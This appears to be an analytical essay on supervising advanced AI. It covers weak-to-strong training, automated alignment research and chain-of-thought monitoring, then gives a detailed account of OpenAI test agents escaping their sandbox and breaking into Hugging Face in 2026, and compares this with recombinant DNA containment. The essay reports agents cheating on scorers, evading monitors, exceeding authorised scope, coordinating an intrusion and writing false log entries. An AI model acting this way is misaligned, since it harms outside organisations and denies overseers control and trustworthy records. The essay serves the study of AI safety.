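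These calculations assume that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. If that's wrong, the estimates could be too low or too high. The steps might share a cause of failure, such as a test that every generation uses. If the test has a 95% chance of being sound and nothing else can go wrong, all eight steps succeed or fail together, and the chain has a 95% chance of success instead of 66%. A later generation might also correct an earlier one's mistakes, which nobody did in Aguirre's chain of schoolchildren. But small flaws could accumulate and make each new model a slightly worse supervisor. If the chance of success starts at 95% and falls by two percentage points at each later step, the whole chain has only about a 36% chance of success.

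### Automated alignment researchers

AI models can also search for better ways to supervise. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a study in which nine copies of the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model worked on the same problem as Burns and colleagues, using two small public models as supervisor and student. Two human researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 in seven days. After another five days, the AI agents reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

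The agents' best method also worked well on mathematics, with a PGR of 0.94, but reached only 0.47 on computer programming. It produced no statistically significant improvement when applied to Claude Sonnet 4, a model Anthropic had built for public use. The agents also tried to cheat. One had the student pick the most common answer to each mathematics problem and ignore the supervisor. The researchers caught this and disqualified the entry, but warned that AI systems might eventually produce an "alien science" that people could not check.

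In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave similar agents the broader job of reducing ten common failures, including deception, revealing private information and agreeing with whatever the user believes. For each failure, five agents proposed training methods, tried them on a small model for about half an hour at a time, and shared their results. A separate program scored the trained models and rejected any that had become significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

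The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents had never seen, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so probably included some luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

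They also tested using a weaker model to train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on a test of its behaviour. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This setup is close to what AI companies hope to do with later generations. However, the two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

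Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. None of the methods that the researchers reported as successes came from cheating, but they note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The study covers only failures that researchers already know how to measure. The agents would have no test to improve on for a new kind of failure. Some failures might appear only after days of independent work, which would make each experiment slow. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

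*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis and colleagues, argues that automated alignment research could go wrong even if no AI agent cheated. Much of this research depends on judgement, such as deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a system is safe. If people and AI agents overlook the same errors, they could become confident in a system that is not aligned. This would be worse than finding no solution, because developers who know they have failed can stop.

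### Reading a model's reasoning

An overseer who can't judge a system's work may still be able to examine how the system produced it. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, in text known as a chain of thought. OpenAI found in its 2025 work on misbehaviour that models about to cheat often stated their plans openly, so a second model could catch them by reading the text. The company called this kind of monitoring one of the few tools people might have for overseeing superhuman models. It also found that training a model not to write such plans could make it hide its intentions while still cheating.

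This kind of monitoring works best if models can't easily disguise their reasoning, and in March 2026 it seemed they couldn't. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, OpenAI asked its models to follow rules while reasoning, such as avoiding a particular word. GPT-5.4 Thinking followed the rules only 0.3% of the time in passages of 10,000 characters.

The picture had changed by September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives the results for passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens, or word fragments. Astra followed instructions to change its reasoning 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. (The March figure was for longer passages, which are harder to control.)

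OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than Sol's because it is less likely to contain evidence of misbehaviour. When researchers told Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage.

OpenAI stresses that its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade the monitors. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks, the monitoring flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. That is good evidence of better alignment if the monitoring would have caught the misbehaviour, but fewer flags could also mean that more of it went unnoticed.

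The decline partly results from how companies choose to build their models. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had traced it to the models' greater ability, their design, their training and the wish to save computing power. A smaller model that writes out long reasoning can sometimes match a stronger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but costs more to run. According to the same study, a model's ability to change its reasoning doesn't prove that it intends to deceive anyone, and in some tests the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

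Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes Astra's "looped" design, which passes information through the same parts of the network several times so that a model can do more work without writing anything down. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the idea further, until people could read none of a model's reasoning.

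Even readable reasoning can mislead an overseer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian report from November, describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reviewed records of GPT-6 Astra breaking rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it could also read the full reasoning. OpenAI published these figures without saying how many records they covered or why the reviewer did worse with the reasoning. A persuasive explanation might make a violation look innocent. However, other researchers have found cases in which reading the reasoning helped.

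The institute also warned that models from the same family may have the same blind spots. Two independent reviewers that each miss 19% of violations would both miss only about 3.6%. If they had identical blind spots, the second would catch nothing the first had missed. Shared weaknesses are a serious problem for reviewers meant to back each other up, though they can make a chain more likely to succeed when every step has to work.

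### From current models to superintelligence

These experiments refute the claim that a weaker system can never usefully direct a stronger one. But the students in Burns and colleagues' experiments had no reason to resist, and in every language task the researchers could calculate the PGR only because they already had the correct answers. If a superintelligence worked on problems that nobody else could solve, people could not calculate such a score to check whether their supervision was working.

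Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK institute and one of the inventors of AI debate, expects a "phase shift" when models become more capable than the people supervising them. In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives* (80000_Hours, 2026), he says that AI companies' plans might work but that all their evidence comes from before this shift. He recalls a DeepMind model that had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. This behaviour did not carry over when the researchers trained it to write poetry as well, and it readily wrote racist poems.

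Irving contrasts his view with that of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to Irving, Amodei argued years ago that good behaviour would carry over as models grew. Burns and colleagues' results offer some support for Amodei's view, since larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did. But the experiments measured whether a model gave correct answers, not what it was motivated to do.

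Failures in these experiments are more informative than successes. A method that can't reliably supervise today's models is unlikely to work on much stronger ones unless the overseers improve as well, whereas a method that works today might still fail once models are further ahead of their overseers. Developers can learn from such failures only if they get another attempt. Irving points out that they can try again if a model turns out less capable than they hoped, but a serious enough alignment failure might be irreversible.

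## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. This was a serious failure of control, but OpenAI was able to repair it. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One was OpenAI's own *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reported on six days the three spent at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests what advanced AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI set the scope of their inquiry and could remove confidential details from their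 report.

### The test

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well an AI system can attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness, and the agent must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full ability, so it switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from attacking software. It tried to isolate each agent from the internet and the other agents. But the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use a shared store of software packages.

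About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public with its safeguards on.

Many of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. If an agent cannot succeed honestly and has been trained not to give up, it will probably look for another way to pass. Agents were more likely to do this the longer OpenAI let them work.

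### Warnings from May to July

The agents had behaved like this before. In May, during training, one agent needed a file it could not access, so it left a note in the package store to ask other agents to upload the file. Others found the note and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity around that time.

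On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to the store. A security alert the next day led staff to the test and the agents' messages, but the staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents used the store so heavily that it failed. Staff then discovered the intrusion, rebuilt the store and closed the flaws they had found. The tests resumed on 7 July.

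Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as signs the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of them could have led to an earlier response. It says the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages.

### The break-in

OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents. On the evening of 8 July, one of them concluded that its task was impossible, found a new way to leave messages in the rebuilt store, and asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using this message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

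On 10 July an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face left exposed on the internet. Early the next morning the same agent found a flaw that revealed private files on a Hugging Face server. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in, and about 700 took part in all. In less than a day they gained administrator-level access to parts of the company's systems. They also downloaded four of its private code repositories. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face said that the agents had reached only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with tests like ExploitGym.

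Early on 12 July many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, and three days later it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

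OpenAI got its first useful alert on 19 July, when agents were breaking into its own infrastructure. While following this up on 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies were investigating the same attack. Hugging Face had noticed and stopped the attack a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

### Why the agents did it

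Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face hoping to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. However, they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents wanted to steal the answers, and OpenAI still said so in its August report.

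Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When the AI had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%.

These figures are uncertain because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the attack, did the classifying, and Wijk and colleagues had no time to check its labels carefully. They could not rule out that it had misled them. But their conclusion doesn't depend only on the labels. Agents that could already calculate every answer had little reason to steal answers, so this account is more convincing than OpenAI's.

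The agents were also wrong about the scorer. They broke into Hugging Face to get around a check on how they had obtained the flags, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

Many of the agents recognised that they were going too far. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." At least one refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. But of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Neither company found evidence that the agents wanted to hurt Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

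### What people had predicted

Researchers had predicted this kind of behaviour. A decade earlier, OpenAI had published examples of "reward hacking", in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* reports that in 2025 METR caught models exploiting bugs to raise their test scores, and that telling them not to had a negligible effect. Anyone who knew that the agents were persistent and that some tasks were impossible could have predicted that the agents would try to cheat. The theory of instrumental convergence also suggests that they would collect passwords and administrator rights, since these are useful for almost any goal.

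OpenAI calls the break-in the first known case of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack together. One agent inherited the notes of the agent that had started the message board, then issued hundreds of assignments. Others developed rules for pausing or vetoing risky actions, and began to sign their messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally posted under another's name. Some agreed to experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the other agents.

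Wijk and colleagues warn that the AI they used may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, heard no objection and went ahead. The agents also failed to find a general way to fool the imaginary scorer during the period studied.

Testing one agent alone would probably not have revealed this behaviour, because the most important inputs were messages from other agents. About 20% of the agents on the message board were taking part in the attack before one of them confirmed the first flaw at Hugging Face, and within hours that had risen to over 90%.

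The incident also shows a limit to the idea that people can predict outcomes without predicting actions. OpenAI knew its agents were trying to get a passing score. But the outcome that mattered to everyone else was the break-in, which for the agents was only a step towards that score. The break-in was especially hard to foresee because it depended on the agents' false belief about the scorer. Someone who knew the agents' goal and assumed they understood the test would have expected them to submit the flags they had calculated.

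However, people may fail to foresee something they could have foreseen. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, arguing that the attack was foreseeable, according to TRT Haber's Turkish report *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. His allegations remain unproven. His case looks strong on the escape, because agents had already used the package store to exchange messages, reach the internet and obtain administrator access. OpenAI also discovered afterwards that one of the research model's training runs had produced more and more attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure. It is harder to argue that anyone should have expected 700 agents to attack the same company.

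### Pauses and further escapes

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August the company also paused frontier training and moved resources to safety work. Part of this pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI's largest planned training run restarted on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted cybersecurity tests by outside evaluators and suspended its riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

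On 20 September another OpenAI research model escaped, this time during training. It exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the training run continue for another two hours before people intervened. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models for 11 days. Later that month it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

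OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explained that the company had moved this work to an offline environment and set its strongest models to attack the new defences. According to results quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the attacking agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired these flaws and reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out more difficult routes, which a more capable model might be able to exploit.

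According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), METR and Redwood Research reported other weaknesses on 22 October, after a separate review. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its products, but neither had checked the fixes.

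### Safety cases for training

OpenAI also called for developers to prepare safety cases before large training runs. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Britain requires them from operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. Requiring them for training runs would put the burden on developers to show that their work is safe.

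Developers have usually done most of their safety checks before releasing a model, but OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage in July. The note asking for a missing file dates from training, before the model had reached the cybersecurity tests.

A safety case might not have prevented the break-in. In early July OpenAI could have truthfully argued that it had rebuilt the package store and closed every known flaw. But by 8 July the agents were back on the internet through a flaw nobody had known about. In a better safety case, OpenAI would assume that the agents might get past any single barrier, then show that other barriers would hold or that staff would notice in time to stop them. OpenAI would not need to predict what the agents would do, but somebody would still have to judge whether its assumptions were reasonable.

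### Does this show that containment cannot work?

On one reading, containment is already failing with systems well short of superintelligence. OpenAI was not the only developer with this problem. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests that had been set up incorrectly, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The UK's AI Security Institute found that agents had taken unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8%. By 26 September OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). (A notification does not mean that an agent broke in.)

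On the other reading, these were ordinary engineering errors that people found and fixed. Staff gave thousands of agents the same login for the package store, let a test continue after a security alert and left a configuration error for a model to find. Explaining these errors doesn't require a new theory of intelligence. OpenAI calculated that the monitoring it introduced after July would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In early experiments, the instructions and software that surround its public products could make models over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym.

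OpenAI later called the break-in an "outlier scenario", caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Its own figures make the combination look less rare. About 22% of the tasks may have been impossible, the company had trained the model to be persistent, and agents had been exchanging messages in the package store since May.

The second reading is probably right about the causes, but it is less reassuring than it seems. People build every form of containment, and they make ordinary errors, which is also how pathogens have escaped from well-equipped laboratories. Containment therefore depends on developers finding the errors before the agents do. In July the agents found them first, even after a repair, and a more capable system would presumably find more. OpenAI's use of its own models to attack its defences is sensible because it gives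 the developers a better chance of finding the flaws first.

The incident doesn't show that containment is impossible in principle. Agents on a computer with no network connection could not have broken into Hugging Face by these means. But such agents can't do work that requires the internet, and they could still try to influence the people who read their output. In July one agent found access to an email account and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It consulted the other agents first, and ethical objections stopped the plan.

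The damage was also reversible. Hugging Face cancelled the stolen credentials, and OpenAI rebuilt the affected systems and locked the research model away. But the repair required more than switching off the agents responsible, because on 19 July agents running on a different model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the package store. The later agents had gained capabilities from the earlier ones without either model copying itself.

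Repairs like these depend on reliable records of what happened. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command but had run another. OpenAI reported that no tampering it had observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors ultimately see, which is hard to reconcile with the false entries in the transcripts it supplied. The false entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests meant to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators. The agents also described their plans openly in their reasoning, which made the attack much easier to reconstruct. Investigating it would have been much harder if the agents had been trying to hide from people.

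## Recombinant DNA research: how biologists handled experiments they could not fully predict

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. They put it into bacteria, which copied it every time they divided. Nobody knew for sure what the altered bacteria would do, or how to get them back if they escaped. Biologists paused the most worrying experiments from July 1974 to February 1975, then resumed most of the work under rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments. People who worry about other technologies, including AI, have looked to this episode for guidance ever since.

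### Berg's experiment

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to use SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer, to carry bacterial genes into human cells. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) reports that Berg's student Janet Mertz told a summer course in 1971 that his laboratory also planned to put SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, was alarmed because *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and an escaped bacterium might carry cancer-causing DNA into people. Berg was indignant but dropped that part of the plan. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he could not say for certain that he and his staff were safe.

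In 1972 Berg's group joined three *E. coli* genes and part of a bacterial virus to the DNA of SV40. This was the first hybrid DNA, and Berg did not put it into bacteria. His group's method was slow and difficult, but in 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much easier one. They gave *E. coli* a gene for resistance to an antibiotic, and the bacteria copied and used it. Soon they did the same with frog DNA.

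Scientists began phoning Berg for materials. When he asked about the risks of their experiments, he found that many had not considered any. Many were biochemists who thought of viruses and bacteria as chemicals and had never learned the precautions that microbiologists take.

### The moratorium of 1974

A group of scientists asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards of recombinant DNA research, and the academy turned to Berg. In an open letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) warned that the experiments would create infectious DNA whose properties "cannot be completely predicted in advance". This resembles premise 1 of the argument about AI, although the unpredictability came from combining parts in new ways, not from intelligence.

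The letter asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Other recombinant work could continue, but the letter advised scientists to think carefully before using any animal DNA, since it might contain sequences like those of tumour viruses.

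The moratorium was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or had found adequate ways to stop the new DNA from spreading. Either condition was enough, so researchers who could contain an organism did not have to predict everything about it. The letter acknowledged that the concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the moratorium would delay some worthwhile experiments.

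Cohen and Boyer both signed, even though the request restricted their own work. David Baltimore, who also signed, set aside his studies of polio. No law required anyone to comply. Twenty years later, Berg and Singer (1995) reported in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that all scientists observed the moratorium, including those who thought it unnecessary.

### What the Asilomar conference agreed

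In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the moratorium. Lawyers and 16 journalists joined them. For most of the four days they could not agree on what was safe, because nobody could measure the risks. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, had signed the letter but now wanted to lift the moratorium with or without guidelines.

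On the last evening the lawyers explained that scientists could be personally liable if an experiment hurt someone. One of them, Alex Capron, also told the audience that they were not competent to weigh the benefits of the research against its risks, which he considered a decision for society. The organisers stayed up late, and by morning they had written proposals that nearly everyone would accept.

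In *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) concluded that their own ignorance was a reason for caution. Containment would be part of the design of every experiment, and its strictness would match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The standards would be high at first, and scientists would adjust them as they learned more.

Biologists used four levels of containment. For experiments with minimal risk, they only had to wear laboratory coats, disinfect waste promptly and keep food, drink and cigarettes out of the room. For high-risk experiments, they had to work behind airlocks, in rooms kept at low pressure so that air flowed inwards, and shower on the way out.

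Berg and his co-organisers expected biological barriers to give more protection than laboratory buildings. They wanted researchers to use bacteria too delicate to survive in nature, and to insert genes with carriers that could not move into other organisms. Researchers who relied on these weakened organisms would first have to test them rigorously.

The Asilomar conference set graded containment for most experiments but continued the moratorium on the most dangerous ones, even under the strictest containment. Scientists were not to clone DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or DNA that contained toxin genes, or to grow more than 10 litres of any culture that could make a harmful product.

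The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American research in the field, turned these proposals into detailed guidelines in 1976. The guidelines assigned each experiment a physical containment level, from P1 to P4, and a biological containment level, from EK1 to EK3. EK1 required K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that is unlikely to settle in the human gut. For EK2, scientists had to alter the strain so that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, they also had to feed the weakened bacteria to animals first to confirm that the bacteria were safe.

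A litre of dense culture contains about a trillion bacteria. If all of it escaped and one in 100 million survived, there would be some 10,000 survivors. If the building let out only one bacterium in a million, a million would escape, and the expected number of survivors would be 0.01. The two barriers together are far better than either alone, provided that they fail independently. But one mistake could weaken both. If a technician put an ordinary strain into a flask labelled as the weakened one, the biological barrier would be gone, and colleagues who trusted the label might be less careful about the physical one.

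NIH could enforce its rules by withholding funding, but not against companies that paid for their own research. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the field, and none became law. Cambridge, Massachusetts, did pass a law. Its city council halted the work at Harvard and MIT for three months while a board of residents, including a nun and an engineer, studied the question. The board then recommended that the city adopt the NIH guidelines with some additions.

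The scientists at Asilomar discussed very little besides accidents. Berg and Singer explain that the organisers left out the ethics of genetic engineering because time was short and the applications seemed remote. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was absent. Cobb thinks Meselson would have helped the others understand how someone might deliberately misuse the technique.

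### Chargaff's objection

Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist at Columbia University whose findings had helped to reveal the structure of DNA, thought that no guidelines could make this research acceptable. He attacked them in a letter to *Science*, which Chargaff (1978), in *Heraclitean Fire*, later reprinted. (Nautilus places the letter before the moratorium, but it criticises the NIH guidelines and so must have come later.)

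Chargaff wrote that people can stop splitting the atom or visiting the moon, but "you cannot recall a new form of life." He expected the bacteria to escape no matter what precautions scientists took. The weakened strain did not reassure him, because gut bacteria exchange genes, and an escaped bacterium might pass on its new DNA before it died. He also thought *E. coli* was a foolish choice. Scientists used it because they knew it better than any other organism, but he told them to take the time to study one that could not live in people.

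Chargaff proposed drastic restrictions, including a ban on using any bacterium that lives in humans, a licensing authority that represented the public, and a government monopoly on genetic engineering. He wanted all the research eventually to take place at a single site, such as the army's research centre at Fort Detrick. He complained that the committees behind the guidelines consisted almost entirely of people who favoured the experiments.

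His argument holds even if disaster is unlikely, because even a small chance of a permanent mistake matters a great deal. The people who would bear the risk include future generations, who have no say. Writers on AI have found this part of his argument, the second half of premise 3, the most useful.

### How the fears turned out

By 1995, according to Berg and Singer, scientists had carried out millions of recombinant DNA experiments with no documented harm to public health. Schools were teaching the technique. Some critics had feared that moving genes between unrelated species would breach an evolutionary barrier. Time's *Doomsday* reported that Caltech biologist Robert Sinsheimer shared this worry. Researchers later found that genes sometimes cross between species in nature, too.

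Chargaff was probably wrong that an escaped organism would persist. A bacterium carrying extra genes added for research usually grows more slowly than its wild relatives, which soon crowd it out. An escape may be irreversible in that nobody can collect the bacteria, but they tend to disappear on their own.

The evidence that the fears were exaggerated has grown stronger since 1978. That year, Berg drafted a revision of his original letter, writing that more than 250 studies had shown no sign of harm. This was weak evidence. If 1.2% of such studies did harm, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing 250 harmless ones in a row (0.988^250 ≈ 0.05). Any cancers might also have taken more than four years to appear. Millions of experiments are much better evidence. By the same calculation, if a million experiments do no harm, the true rate of harm is unlikely to be above about three in a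 million.

Perhaps the experiments were dangerous and the precautions worked. Brian Gallagher, who applied the episode to AI in Nautilus in 2015, credits biologists' extreme care for the safe outcome, but he also writes that history proved the critics wrong. Both claims cannot be fully right, because if only great care prevented a catastrophe, Chargaff was right about the danger.

NIH relaxed its rules in 1978, moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern in January 1980, and made the guidelines voluntary the following year. Many more laboratories then did the same kinds of work with fewer precautions, and still nobody found any harm. Most of the experiments were therefore probably harmless from the start. Luck is unlikely to explain millions of uneventful experiments, although that many might still not reveal a danger that arises once in ten million.

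This reasoning does not apply to the experiments that biologists continued to restrict, such as cloning potentially lethal combinations of DNA. Precautions may well have prevented accidents there, but we cannot determine from the record how many.

That does not make the moratorium a mistake either, since the scientists had to decide before they had the evidence. Watson thought it was a mistake, and compared the affair to the rush to build fallout shelters in the early 1960s. The moratorium delayed research only briefly, but Berg spent years in political disputes that he called nightmarish. The National Library of Medicine's history is more favorable, and says that a common set of rules helped the work go forward and calmed the public.

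### The four biosafety levels

American laboratories now sort their work with dangerous microbes into four biosafety levels, each adding precautions to the one below. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and NIH produce the standard manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, whose first edition came out in 1984. The table's examples for the first three levels come from Lab Manager's *What Are Biosafety Levels?* and the University of Richmond's *BSL designations*.

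| Level | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Basic hygiene. Staff can work on an open bench, with a door between the laboratory and the rest of the building. |
| 2 | *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of skin infections | Restricted entry through self-closing doors. Staff use ventilated safety cabinets for many procedures. |
| 3 | The bacterium that causes tuberculosis, which spreads through the air | Two sets of doors, and air that flows into the laboratory rather than out of it. |
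| 4 | Ebola virus | Sealed suits with their own air supply, or sealed cabinets. Staff shower on leaving, and the laboratory filters its air and sterilises its waste. |

Biosafety levels apply to the work being done, although people often speak of a "level 4 virus". Lab Manager explains that the same organism may need different levels depending on what researchers do with it, how much they use and how concentrated it is. Similarly, the AI models that broke into Hugging Face needed much stronger containment for a hacking test than they would have needed to answer customers' questions.

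The manual is advisory, and its editors stress that no document could list every combination of risks. Laboratories are supposed to assess each project for themselves. This makes the system flexible but dependent on people noticing what could go wrong. Anthropic later borrowed the idea of four rising levels for its AI models.

### Accidents and pauses

The worst known laboratory release of anthrax happened in April 1979 in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Spores escaped from a secret military facility and drifted over the city, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Meselson, the biologist who had not been at Asilomar, later led a team that mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility. Anthrax rarely passes between people, so the outbreak ended once the cloud had gone,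 but an equally large release of a contagious disease could have been far worse.

American government laboratories had some of the best equipment and training in the world, but in 2014 they reported three lapses within weeks of one another, according to Nautilus. None of the lapses made anyone ill. CDC staff handled anthrax that they wrongly thought was dead. Another CDC laboratory accidentally mixed the deadly H5N1 bird flu virus with a mild strain and sent the mixture to other researchers. Then someone found old vials of smallpox in a cardboard box on the NIH campus.

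Scientists already knew what anthrax, H5N1 and smallpox could do. These failures happened because people mislabelled, mishandled or forgot about the organisms, so better prediction would not have helped much, though better checking might have.

Even a very low accident rate adds up across many laboratories. Suppose that each laboratory has a 0.2% chance per year of letting a dangerous organism escape, and that 50 laboratories work for 10 years. That makes 500 laboratory-years, so the chance of at least one escape is

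1 − (1 − 0.002)^500 ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. The 0.2% is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that accidents are independent. To bring the total risk below 1%, each laboratory would have to keep its own below about one in 50,000 per year. With five laboratories instead of 50, the chance of an escape would be about 10%, and with one it would be about 2%. Chargaff's proposal to do all the work in one place looks less eccentric in this light, though a single laboratory that did everyone's experiments would probably have a higher accident rate of its own. Most escapes also cause no outbreak, so 63% is not the chance of a disaster.

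The 2014 lapses came during an argument about gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new abilities. Sometimes they make it more dangerous in order to learn how it might evolve. In 2011 two teams reported that they had altered H5N1 to spread through the air between ferrets. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new work of this kind on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a special review of each risky proposal.

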